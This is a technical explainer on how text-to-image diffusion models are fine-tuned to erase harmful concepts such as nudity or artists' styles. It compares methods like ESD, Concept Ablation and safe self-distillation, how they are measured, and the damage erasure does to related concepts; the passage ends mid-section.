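# Safety fine-tuning of diffusion models and the cost of retraining for new harmful concepts

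## What is safety fine-tuning of an image generator, and why is it done?

In safety fine-tuning, a developer trains a finished image generator further so that it stops producing certain content, such as nudity, gore, a real person's face or a living artist's style. These generators are text-to-image models, which turn a written description (the prompt) into a picture, and they are either diffusion models or the closely related flow-matching models. Most published methods take one named concept and change the model until prompts for that concept no longer produce it. Researchers call this concept erasure, or unlearning.

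### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise. In training, the developer adds random noise to captioned images, and a neural network learns to predict that noise from the noisy image and its caption. Once it has trained on enough images, the network can start from pure noise and remove part of the predicted noise at each step, often for about 50 steps, to produce a clean picture.

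Much of the research on erasure uses Stable Diffusion, a family of models that the company Stability AI first released in August 2022. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, divide it into three parts. An autoencoder compresses images into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and expands latents back into images. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. Between them sits the denoising network, a U-Net, which does its work on the latent. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the U-Net has about 860 million weights and the text encoder 123 million. Training minimises the squared error of the noise prediction:

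$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent at step $t$, $c$ is the encoded prompt, $\epsilon$ is the added noise, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the prediction of that noise by a network with weights $\theta$. Flow-matching models such as Black Forest Labs' FLUX predict a velocity from noise towards image instead of the noise.

The prompt enters the U-Net through cross-attention layers, a design that Stable Diffusion takes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). Each position in the image produces a query vector. Each word vector passes through two weight matrices, one producing a key and the other a value. The layer compares queries with keys and hands each position a weighted average of the values:

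$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) these weights appear as maps that link every word to the regions of the picture it influences. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, describe the cross-attention weights as a "gateway to the prompt". They also found that the other layers contribute to a visual concept even when the prompt does not mention it, which matters for nudity, since a picture can contain it without anyone having typed the word.

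At generation time nearly every system strengthens the prompt by classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. The network makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t) + \alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t)\right]$$

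With $\alpha = 0$ the prompt has no effect, and with $\alpha = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Above 1, the result also moves away from what the model would generate without a prompt, according to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026). Gandikota and colleagues use 7.5 in their image-quality tests. One network can make predictions both with and without a prompt because its developers withhold some captions during training. For later versions of Stable Diffusion v1, they dropped the text for 10% of the examples, according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. The bracket in the formula is, in effect, the model's estimate of what a prompt adds to a picture. Reversing its sign pushes the picture away from the concept, and both an early erasure method and safety guidance during generation rely on this.

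### Where the harmful output comes from

Developers train these models on images and captions collected from the web. Stable Diffusion's training data came from LAION-5B, which has about five billion image-caption pairs. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* states that the dataset contains adult, violent and sexual content, and the CompVis card for version 1 states that the model is not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms. *VisualErase* (2026) notes that checking every image at that scale remains difficult. As a result, models can reproduce explicit material, recognisable people and artists' styles.

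Until recently, nobody had isolated the effect of unsafe training images on a model's output. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the same flow-matching model on datasets that differed only in size and share of unsafe images. They generated 10,000 images from each version, 90% of them from prompts intended to produce unsafe content. With no flagged images in the training data, 16.6% of the output was unsafe. That rate rose to 20.6% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, and to 26.4% when 9.6% were. The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output in a dataset of eight million and 26.2% in a dataset of one million. On harmless prompts, the rate stayed near 1% for every version, so ordinary users would not have noticed the contamination.

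*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) traces a surge in non-consensual intimate imagery after 2022 to a small number of models with pornography in their training data, publicly downloadable weights and weak safeguards. It cites figures from the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, whose tip line received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, though not all of these reports concern images.

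### Three places to intervene

A developer can filter the training data, change the trained weights, or screen prompts and finished images while the system runs.

Filtering the training data arguably addresses the cause most directly, and there is evidence that it helps. Stability AI filtered explicit images out of the data for Stable Diffusion 2. When Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai, a large site for sharing models and images, three explicit search terms returned 128 results for the 2.x models and more than 179,000 for version 1, although they note that changes in architecture or users' tastes may explain part of the gap. But models trained on filtered data still produce unsafe images. Gandikota and colleagues ran 4,703 prompts from I2P, a standard set of prompts that tend to elicit inappropriate images, and a detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and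 417 from version 2.0. Friedrich and colleagues removed every training image that any of four classifiers had flagged, and the resulting model still produced unsafe images at a rate of 13.6%. They attribute this to the network's ability to combine individually safe parts into unsafe pictures.

It is less clear whether filtering reduces image quality. Friedrich and colleagues measured no loss, but users complained that Stable Diffusion 2.0 was poor at celebrities and artists as well as nudity. The effect probably depends on how broad the filter is. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) found that removing all images of children made the model worse at child-related concepts generally. The more basic problem for developers is that filtering happens before training, so it is hard to extend to concepts that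 emerge later, as Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeDiffusion-R1*.

Screening prompts and outputs, by contrast, is inexpensive, and an operator can update the filters the day a new problem appears. It can work reasonably well when the model runs only on a company's own servers. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 combined such filters with data filtering and account suspensions, and Kamachee and colleagues know of no successful large-scale use of DALL-E 2 to make intimate images of individuals. But closed systems can still be misused. In late December 2025, users of Grok's image editing produced as many as 7,751 sexualised images an hour.

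External filters offer little protection once a model's weights are public, because they are separate software that users run on their own computers and can switch off. Stable Diffusion v1 shipped with a safety checker that, according to *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), replaced explicit images with black ones, and users soon disabled it. A change to the weights can't be switched off in this way because it is part of the model itself. This is the main argument for erasure, and Gandikota and colleagues made a strong version of it in 2023, writing that their method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights".

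In a literature review, Kamachee and colleagues call most current unlearning methods brittle because adversarial prompts, or a little fine-tuning on examples of the removed concept, can partly recover it. Creţu and colleagues found the same weakness in data filtering, since fine-tuning can teach a concept to a model whose training data excluded it. For models with public weights, the realistic aim is therefore to make misuse slower and harder. Changing the weights also risks damaging the model's ability to draw everything else, which an external filter does not.

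### Why developers do not simply train again

The cleanest way to remove a concept from a model would be to delete it from the training data and retrain from scratch. Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, consider it computationally infeasible to do this for every request. They estimate that retraining Stable Diffusion v2 would take roughly 150,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour).

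Lee and colleagues take the figure of 150,000 processor-hours from Gandikota and colleagues, who cite the model card for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The CompVis card for version 1 does list that figure, but Stability AI's card for version 2 lists 200,000 hours, under a heading that still reads "Stable Diffusion v1". The usual figure therefore probably belongs to the older model and understates the processor time needed to train the newer one. The order of magnitude is the same either way. On the 256 processors that both cards specify, 150,000 hours is about 24 days and 200,000 is about 33.

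Large new models are still expensive to train. *Z-Image* (2025) reports 314,000 GPU-hours, at a cost of under 630,000 US dollars, for a model with six billion weights. *Asuka-FM* (2026) estimates more than 100,000 GPU-hours for FLUX.1 dev, but describes a small model, with 0.21 billion weights, that took 149 hours on a single consumer graphics card. A company that can afford one large run could perhaps afford a second, but it could not sensibly retrain each time someone identifies another unwanted concept, particularly when the new model may still draw that concept, as Stable Diffusion 2.0 did. Gandikota and colleagues' erasure method takes 1,000 update steps on one example at a time, whereas training the base version of Stable Diffusion v2 took 1.4 million steps on 2,048 images each.

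### The vocabulary of erasure

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a network that already works, usually with small updates and a narrow goal. It can change all the weights or only some, such as the cross-attention matrices. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it, giving $W + BA$. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 4, LoRA trains 8,000 numbers instead of a million. The trained matrices form an adapter, a small file that a user can attach or detach. Erasure methods use adapters to remove concepts, but people also use them to add concepts. Civitai hosts thousands of adapters for video models alone, some of them specialised for explicit content.

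The target concept is the one to be erased. Many methods pair it with an anchor concept, a harmless substitute that the model should draw instead, so a request for a Van Gogh might yield a painting in no particular artist's style. (Kim and Qi use "target" for the substitute.) The retain set is the list of concepts or prompts, such as other painters, that the method explicitly protects during erasure.

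### How researchers measure the result

Lee and colleagues use an image classifier to compute two scores for the erasure of styles and objects. Unlearning accuracy is the share of images, generated from prompts that name an erased concept, in which the classifier does not find that concept. Retention accuracy is the share of images of other concepts in which it finds the right one. When a style is erased, they measure retention separately for other styles (in-domain) and for objects (cross-domain), because erasing a concept tends to damage similar concepts more. Unlearning accuracy means little alone, since a model that produces only static would score close to 100%. Kim and Qi's "erasure success rate", despite its name, is the share of images in which the concept is still present, so lower is better.

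To measure nudity, most papers generate images from the I2P prompts and count what a detector, usually NudeNet, flags. Gandikota and colleagues reduced the count for Stable Diffusion v1.4 from 796 images to 134. Kumar and colleagues counted 646 detections for the same model before editing. The detector's confidence threshold is one likely source of such differences, so *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports its nudity rates at four confidence levels. Results also depend on the choice of detector. When Friedrich and colleagues ran four safety classifiers on the same images, the share rated unsafe ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%.

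CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt, using CLIP, a network that places pictures and text in a common space. It is a coarse measure, since real photographs scored lower (0.1561) in Gandikota and colleagues' tests than images from the original model (0.1592) or from the model after erasure (0.1585).

Image quality usually means FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance. An image-recognition network converts two sets of images into feature vectors, and FID compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the two sets:

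$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower FID means the model's images are closer to a reference set, which varies between papers. Many use photographs from COCO, a public collection of captioned everyday scenes. Others, such as *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026), use the unedited model's images, in which case FID measures how much the edit changed the images, not their quality. The two choices can give opposite results for the same edit. Against photographs, Gandikota and colleagues' erased model scored 13.68 and the original 14.50, an apparent improvement that they attribute to the absence of nudity in COCO. Against the original model's images, any such shift would count as damage.

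Changing only the reference set can change FID substantially. One of Friedrich and colleagues' models has an FID of 27.9 against COCO photographs and 4.6 against its own training data. Sharing a reference set is not enough to make FIDs from different laboratories comparable. The strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, a guidance method, has an FID of 18.76 in its original paper, but Gandikota and colleagues got 25.29 when they ran it themselves.

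## How does fine-tuning make a model stop drawing something?

In ordinary training, the network learns to predict the noise that the developer added to a picture. Erasure has no such target, because no dataset shows what a model should draw for "Van Gogh" once that concept has been erased. One option is to reverse training by increasing the error on pictures of the unwanted concept. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, with a penalty on large weight changes. The longer they trained, the noisier the pictures became, and pictures of similar concepts also got worse.

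The methods that work train the network to match a different prediction whenever the prompt names the target. They differ mainly in where that prediction comes from. Researchers worked out the main options in 2023, and current methods still start from them. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses two of them, Erased Stable Diffusion and Concept Ablation, as baselines.

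### Erased Stable Diffusion

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, needs no pictures, only the name of the concept. Its aim is to make an image less probable the more strongly the original model associates that image with the concept $c$:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta_0}(x)}{P_{\theta_0}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights, $\theta$ for the new ones, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. With $\eta = 0$ nothing changes. By Bayes' rule, $P(c \mid x)$ is proportional to $P(x \mid c)/P(x)$. A diffusion model's noise prediction is, up to sign and scale, the gradient of the log probability of a noisy image, so taking logarithms and gradients turns the ratio into a sum of predictions that the original model can already make:

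$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_0(z_t, \varnothing) - \eta\left[\epsilon_0(z_t, c) - \epsilon_0(z_t, \varnothing)\right]$$

where $\epsilon_0$ is the original model's prediction. The bracket is the same difference that classifier-free guidance amplifies, now with a minus sign in front. Gandikota and colleagues enlarged this difference tenfold and decoded it into a picture, and the patterns and attributes of the concept were visible in it.

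Training uses two copies of the network, one frozen and one that changes. At each step, the changing copy starts from noise and partly denoises it under a prompt that names the concept. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in this half-finished picture twice, once with the concept's name and once with an empty prompt, and the formula combines the two predictions into a target. The changing copy also predicts the noise with the name, and the optimiser adjusts that copy's weights to reduce the squared difference from the target. After 1,000 steps, the developer discards the frozen copy. *CRCE* (2025) classes the procedure as self-distillation, since the model learns only from its own earlier state.

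Suppose one of the thousands of numbers in the original model's prediction is 0.2 with an empty prompt and 0.5 with the concept's name. The concept then contributes 0.3. With $\eta = 1$, the target is $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$, which is as far below the empty-prompt value as 0.5 is above it.

Guidance amplifies the effect when someone generates an image. At a scale of 7.5, the guided prediction is $0.2 + 7.5 \times 0.3 = 2.45$ before erasure and $0.2 + 7.5 \times (-0.3) = -2.05$ after it. Guidance now pushes the picture away from the concept as strongly as it used to push towards it. This assumes that the empty-prompt prediction stays at 0.2, which the ESD loss does not enforce.

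Raising $\eta$ strengthens the erasure but does more damage to unrelated objects. Gandikota and colleagues removed 83% of nudity cases with $\eta = 1$, 88% with $\eta = 3$ and 92% with $\eta = 10$. Some concepts were harder to erase. After they tried to erase "church" with $\eta = 1$, an image classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of the pictures, compared with 73.8% before. The model had mostly stopped drawing the crosses but still drew the buildings.

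### Which layers to train

ESD has two variants. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image, and it suits concepts that appear only when the prompt names them, such as an artist's style. ESD-u trains the other layers, and Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for concepts such as nudity that can appear without being named. When they erased Van Gogh's style with ESD-u, traces of it also vanished from pictures in other artists' styles, whereas ESD-x mostly affected pictures whose prompts named him.

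Thirteen people also rated, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that a picture came from the same artist as five genuine works. Imitations by the original model averaged 3.21, not far below the artists' real work at 3.85. After ESD-x, the average for imitations fell to 1.12.

The advice about nudity has held up less well. *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023) tested 5,000 images generated from prompts that combined a country's name with the word "body". A detector found nudity in 74.2% of the original model's images, in 43.3% after ESD-u and in 14.3% after ESD-x, both with $\eta = 3$. The choice of prompts may explain the disagreement. Kim and colleagues' prompts all mention a body, which the cross-attention layers can respond to, while many of the I2P prompts that Gandikota and colleagues used give no verbal hint of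 nudity.

Later work has tended to use ESD-x anyway. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) mainly uses it because training more of the network can significantly degrade other concepts. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* also uses it, with 200 steps per concept instead of 1,000 and ten times the learning rate.

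Fine-tuning can also edit the text encoder. Kumari and colleagues found that training only the text embedding erased a concept about as well as training cross-attention, but that a slightly misspelt name brought the concept back. AdvUnlearn, a successor to ESD, also trains the text encoder but defends it against adversarial prompts, and *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* reports that AdvUnlearn was most robust when it trained the text encoder. So the training procedure probably matters as much as the choice of layers.

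### Copying an anchor or an empty prompt

ESD trains the network to move away from a concept but doesn't specify what it should draw instead. *All but One* (2023) reports that the erased concept tends to turn into something completely unrelated, and that the layout of other pictures gets worse.

Concept Ablation, the method of Kumari and colleagues, has the developer choose an anchor, such as "cat" for Grumpy Cat. They set out to make the distribution of images for the target prompt match the original model's distribution for the anchor prompt, and they measure the mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a diffusion model this reduces to a difference between two noise predictions:

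$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[w_t \lVert \mathrm{sg}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, a) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c)\rVert\right]$$

where $a$ is the anchor prompt, $c$ the same prompt with the target in place of the anchor, and $w_t$ a weight that depends on the denoising step. The symbol sg, for stop-gradient, means that the optimiser treats the anchor's prediction as fixed and may only move the target's. Strictly, that prediction should come from a frozen copy of the original model. Kumari and colleagues take it from the network in training, which saves memory, on the assumption that its response to the anchor hardly changes.

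To erase Grumpy Cat, "Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models" used ChatGPT to write 200 prompts about cats and generated 1,000 pictures from them. It then replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in the prompts and trained the model to respond to the new prompts as it had to the originals. A simpler variant pairs the ordinary cat pictures with the Grumpy Cat captions and resumes normal training, but this variant learned more slowly and did worse on characters such as Nemo and R2D2.

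The method changes how the model responds to particular wordings, so other wordings can still produce the removed concept. After Kumari and colleagues removed Van Gogh, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced *The Starry Night*, and they had to erase that phrase separately. This seems to be partly because the training pictures show only the anchor. Training on pictures of the target instead also removed famous paintings, but it made the erasure of characters and objects slightly less precise.

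Kim and colleagues object that many harms have no obvious anchor. A cat can stand in for Grumpy Cat, but it is unclear what should replace violence or nudity. In their method, safe self-distillation, the network learns to respond to the target's name as if the prompt were empty:

$$L = \lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \mathrm{sg}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)\rVert_2^2$$

Formally, this is Concept Ablation with an empty anchor. Kim and colleagues train only the cross-attention layers and keep a second copy of the model whose weights are a running average of the weights in training. The averaged copy generates the partly denoised images used for training, and it is also the model they release. When they erased Van Gogh's style, the copy in training drifted towards photographs of sunflowers, while the averaged copy still produced paintings of them, but not in his style.

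The table extends the one-number example to all three methods. It assumes the anchor's prediction is 0.4 and the empty-prompt prediction stays at 0.2.

| Method | What the prediction for the target's name should match | Value | After guidance at 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | – | 0.5 | 2.45 |
| Concept Ablation | Prediction for the anchor | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Safe self-distillation | Prediction for an empty prompt | 0.2 | 0.2 |
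| ESD, $\eta = 1$ | Empty-prompt prediction minus the concept's contribution | −0.1 | −2.05 |
| ESD, $\eta = 3$ | Empty-prompt prediction minus three times that contribution | −0.7 | −6.55 |

After safe self-distillation, guidance has nothing left to amplify, so the result does not depend on the guidance scale a user picks. Kim and colleagues present this as an advantage over ESD, whose effect grows with the scale. Their model showed nudity in 1.7% of the "body" images, compared with 14.3% for ESD-x. When they erased 20 harmful concepts together, the rates were 12.6% and 47.4%. They suggest that ESD's reversed directions partly cancel when there are many concepts. They avoid this by putting all 20 names into one prompt and generating each training image from a single concept.

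The comparison comes from the inventors of the winning method and covers only one kind of prompt, but *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) offers some support. It notes that several methods that apply negative guidance only during generation also struggled to reduce nudity below a certain level, and it speculates that negative guidance is a poor target for so common a concept. Both solutions have side effects. According to *All but One*, safe self-distillation also disturbs the composition of pictures before it erases well, and Concept Ablation affects nearby concepts.

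### Terms that protect everything else

A loss that mentions only the target leaves the optimiser free to alter any other output on the way. *CRCE* names this as ESD's main limitation. Most later methods therefore add a second term. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* writes the common pattern as

$$\lVert \epsilon_\theta(c) - \epsilon_0(a)\rVert_2^2 + \lVert \epsilon_\theta(n) - \epsilon_0(n)\rVert_2^2$$

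with the noisy latent left out for brevity. The first part erases by pulling the target $c$ towards the anchor $a$. The second keeps the response to some neutral prompt $n$ where it was.

Training a model to stop drawing "Grumpy Cat" can also make it worse at drawing ordinary cats, because the phrase contains the word "cat". To prevent this, Kumari and colleagues added the normal training loss on cat pictures with cat captions. Other methods protect a list of concepts, called a retain set, by penalising any difference between the original and edited models on those concepts. Receler, a successor to ESD, uses a separate detector to mark where the target appears in a picture, and an extra loss term to discourage changes elsewhere.

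These terms protect the concepts that the developer included in the retain set. They protect a prompt outside the set only if the network processes it much like a prompt in the set. This is one reason measured damage to other concepts varies so much between methods.

### Limiting which weights change

A developer can also restrict the edit itself. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, look for the weights that matter most to the unwanted concept and freeze the rest. They compute the ordinary training loss on pictures of the concept, take its gradient with respect to every weight, and keep the weights whose gradient is large:

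$$m = \mathbb{1}\left(\lvert\nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta_0)\rvert \ge \gamma\right)$$

The mask $m$ is 1 for a weight that may change and 0 for one that may not. The threshold $\gamma$ is set at the median, so the mask narrows the edit but still lets half the weights change, which is a large number.

Within the mask, Fan and colleagues train the model's prediction for the target concept to match its prediction for another concept, and they add the normal training loss on the remaining data. The first part closely resembles Concept Ablation with an arbitrary anchor, but they adapted it from an older image classification technique that assigns random labels to the data a model should forget.

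To check that the choice of weights matters, they erased aeroplanes from a small model and compared their mask with a random one of the same size. With the random mask, the model produced noise when asked for an aeroplane, and its pictures of some other classes got worse. The evidence is sample images, but the contrast is clear enough to rule out that restricting training to any set of weights would work. Lee and colleagues later measured importance in a related way, multiplying each weight by its gradient, and trained only the highest-scoring few per cent.

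How much SalUn improves on ESD is less clear. On ten object classes, Fan and colleagues report that the erased class was absent from 99.8% of images with SalUn and 99.4% with ESD. For churches, they report 98.6% with ESD, but Gandikota and colleagues, using the same kind of prompt and classifier, still found a church in more than half of their ESD images. The two groups must have run ESD with different settings. This discrepancy is far larger than the gap between SalUn and ESD, so a ranking based on one group's rerun of another's method deserves caution. The difference looked larger for nudity, where SalUn left the fewest detections in every category of body part.

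### What the edit changes inside the model

Fine-tuning changes how the network itself responds to a concept. *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, a November 2026 audit of erased models, finds that fine-tuning shifts the predictions for a concept further than closed-form edits do, while guidance during generation leaves them essentially unchanged.

Erasure with an anchor is mostly a matter of learning. Lee and colleagues compared the weight changes from many runs of Concept Ablation and found that the anchor determined them more than the target did. Different targets with the same anchor produced highly correlated changes. They interpret this as the network relearning the anchor and writing it over the target. They infer a trade-off when removing several concepts, since one shared anchor may confine the changes to a small part of the model, while separate anchors may spread them more widely.

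They also examined the path between the original weights $\theta_0$ and the erased weights $\theta_1$ by mixing the two:

$$\theta(s) = (1 - s)\,\theta_0 + s\,\theta_1$$

As $s$ rose from 0 to 1, many concepts disappeared suddenly rather than fading. The pictures looked the same over a wide range of $s$, and a classifier recognised the target in nearly all of them. Then, at a value of $s$ that differed between concepts, recognition dropped to zero. A classifier that returns a single label will exaggerate any such drop, but the pictures themselves also changed abruptly.

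Fine-tuning may move the weights most of the way to their final values without any visible effect, so the size of the weight change is a poor guide to whether a concept is gone. Averaging several separately erased models can bring concepts back, because the average may fall below the threshold for erasing some of them. Running an erasure adapter at reduced strength presumably can too, since scaling an adapter is the same as mixing the original and erased models' weights.

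### Choosing the anchor

If the anchor shapes the edit, a poor choice should cause more damage. Kumari and colleagues saw little sign of this in 2023 when they replaced Grumpy Cat with "British shorthair cat" and with "Felidae", the cat family. Both anchors worked well, but both were close to Grumpy Cat, the only target in this test.

*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* reports experiments on 25 object classes in five groups, such as dogs, vehicles and musical instruments. In each group, the researchers erased one class with seven anchors: a synonym, two related classes, the general category, two unrelated classes and an empty prompt. They generated 500 pictures of each class and counted how often a classifier ranked the right class among its top five guesses.

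Synonym anchors did the least harm to other classes but also erased the target least effectively, which makes sense because a model that draws a "waste collection vehicle" when asked for a garbage truck still draws a garbage truck. Unrelated anchors did about as much harm as an empty prompt. The best preservation in all five groups came from a close relative that was not a synonym, such as a Clumber spaniel for an English springer or a moving van for a garbage truck. Kumari and colleagues' two cat anchors fit this description fairly well, so the 2023 and 2025 results are compatible.

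The finding also counts against the empty prompt of safe self-distillation, at least for objects. For nudity the old difficulty remains, because a developer still has to think of a close relative that is acceptable. The same researchers therefore let the training procedure search for the anchor. Their method, Adaptive Guided Erasure, solves

$$\min_\theta\, \max_a \left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(c) - \epsilon_0(a)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert \epsilon_\theta(a) - \epsilon_0(a)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

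The inner search looks for an anchor that makes both terms large. A large first term rules out synonyms, because their predictions would be too close to the target's. The second term is largest for the concept the edit currently disturbs most, usually a near neighbour of the target. The outer step then trains the model to erase the target by shifting it towards that anchor, while leaving the anchor itself unchanged. The anchor may be a blend of several words. For nudity, the search passed through "model", "drawing" and "toy".

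In a test that erased five of ten object classes at once, Adaptive Guided Erasure removed the targets about as thoroughly as Concept Ablation (98.1% against 98.4%). It preserved the other five classes better, with a classifier recognising them in 73.6% of images, compared with 44.2% for Concept Ablation. On I2P prompts, 1.5% of Adaptive Guided Erasure's images showed exposed body parts, compared with 2.4% for ESD and 9.3% for Concept Ablation. Concept Ablation's weak result is what we would expect from Kim and colleagues' objection about nudity, though the methods differ in more than their anchors.

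This advice is harder to apply to a long list of concepts because of the trade-off that Lee and colleagues describe. Different targets have different close relatives, so a developer who follows the advice needs many anchors, which may spread the changes across more of the model.

### From Stable Diffusion to FLUX

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion, but the losses carry over easily to flow-matching models. The ESD formula, for example, works just as well with velocities in place of noise predictions. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes one such adaptation, which adds a penalty on attention to the target's words and alternates between erasing the target and preserving a set of unrelated concepts.

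The results carry over less easily to FLUX. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) tested ESD on FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast version of FLUX. ESD removed artists' styles well, but adversarial prompts still produced nudity in 69.6% of attempts. It hardly distinguished the objects it was supposed to erase (a score of 54.8%) from those it was supposed to keep (55.4%). *FlowErase-RL* attributes these problems to FLUX's architecture, which has a transformer instead of Stable Diffusion's U-Net, an additional text encoder, and a different way of encoding positions.

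The guidance setting may also have contributed. The tests ran at a scale of 1, where guidance does not amplify anything, so in the one-number example ESD would move the prediction only from 0.5 to −0.1. *FlowErase-RL* trains on rewards, such as a nudity detector's scores, instead of a target prediction. This cut the success rate of the adversarial prompts to 8.8%.

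## What does erasing one concept do to the rest of the model?

Erasing one concept usually damages others, mostly those that look like it or tend to appear with it. A model with "cat" erased may draw distorted tigers, or none, while its houses look the same as before. Methods that erase a concept more thoroughly often damage other concepts more.

### Damage to similar concepts

In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) built EraseBench, a benchmark of more than 100 concepts, to measure this damage. It covers four kinds of related concepts: objects that look alike (cat and tiger), artists with similar styles (Monet and Pissarro), members of the same category (goldfish and guppy), and pairs that people mention together (sun and moon). They erased one main concept at a time from Stable Diffusion v1.4, generated ten images for each of more than ten prompts per concept,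 and used CLIP to classify what the images showed.

They tested ESD, Receler, AdvUnlearn and two methods that work differently, Unified Concept Editing (UCE) and MACE. UCE is a closed-form edit, which means it calculates new cross-attention weights directly, without a training loop, and so needs very little compute. MACE combines a closed-form edit with a LoRA adapter for each erased concept. The table gives the percentage of images in which CLIP recognised the concept named in the prompt.

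| Method | Erased object | Similar objects | Erased artist | Similar artists | Other half of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 86.5 | 85.0 | 72.3 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 15.1 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 21.1 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 8.7 | 22.8 | 57.5 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 20.2 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 14.5 | 27.4 | 64.6 |

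Four of the five methods cut recognition of similar objects from 85.0% to between 64% and 66%. UCE cut it only to 82.7%, but it also left the erased object recognisable in 41.8% of images, so it seems to do less damage partly because it erases less. Synonyms and sub-types such as "kitten" should disappear along with "cat", but CLIP still recognised them in 68.3% of images after UCE, compared with 20% after Receler. However, Receler did the most damage to artists and to members of the same category, where recognition fell from 92.1% to 36.7%.

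Results for single concepts vary a lot around these averages. After UCE erased "goat", recognition of sheep fell from 99% to 37%. After AdvUnlearn erased "cat", the classifier still recognised 99% of tigers, but also 87% of kittens. Some of this variation is probably noise in the classifier, which recognised only 37% of the goats generated by the original model.

### Recognisable but distorted

A generated image can be recognisable and still contain distortions, such as a tiger with a misshapen leg. Amara and colleagues measured these distortions with a model trained on people's ratings of generated images. A higher artifact score means fewer visible distortions. After "cat" was erased, the score for similar animals fell from 87.7 to 72.4 with UCE, 73.5 with MACE and 74.6 with AdvUnlearn. UCE had no advantage on this score, although it preserved recognition best on average. A separate score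 for visual appeal also fell for cats, goats and goldfish, but not for locks.

Another test measured how well images followed the details of their prompts. Google's Gemini 1.5 model generated questions about each prompt, such as whether a certain object was present, and then answered them from the image. For unerased concepts, the share of correct answers was 77.6% with the original model. It fell by 3.4 points with UCE, 9.0 with AdvUnlearn and 9.8 with MACE. The test covered only four erased concepts (goat, goldfish, cat and Van Gogh), but all three drops were statistically significant.

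Human judges broadly agreed. Eleven people each compared 50 pairs of images, one from the original model and one from the model after UCE. They tended to prefer the originals for overall quality and lack of distortions, but were closer to neutral on which image better matched its prompt. Nine other people gave similar verdicts on AdvUnlearn. The participants in the main study all came from the researchers' institution, and the images showed only concepts close to the erased one, so the comparison is weak evidence of how ordinary users would rate the edited model.

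### Why neighbours suffer

Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, offer an explanation for one family of closed-form methods. These methods work on the value vectors that cross-attention passes to the image. They find a direction $d$ (of length 1) that represents the target, and remove the part of every value vector $v$ that lies along it:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot d)\,d$$

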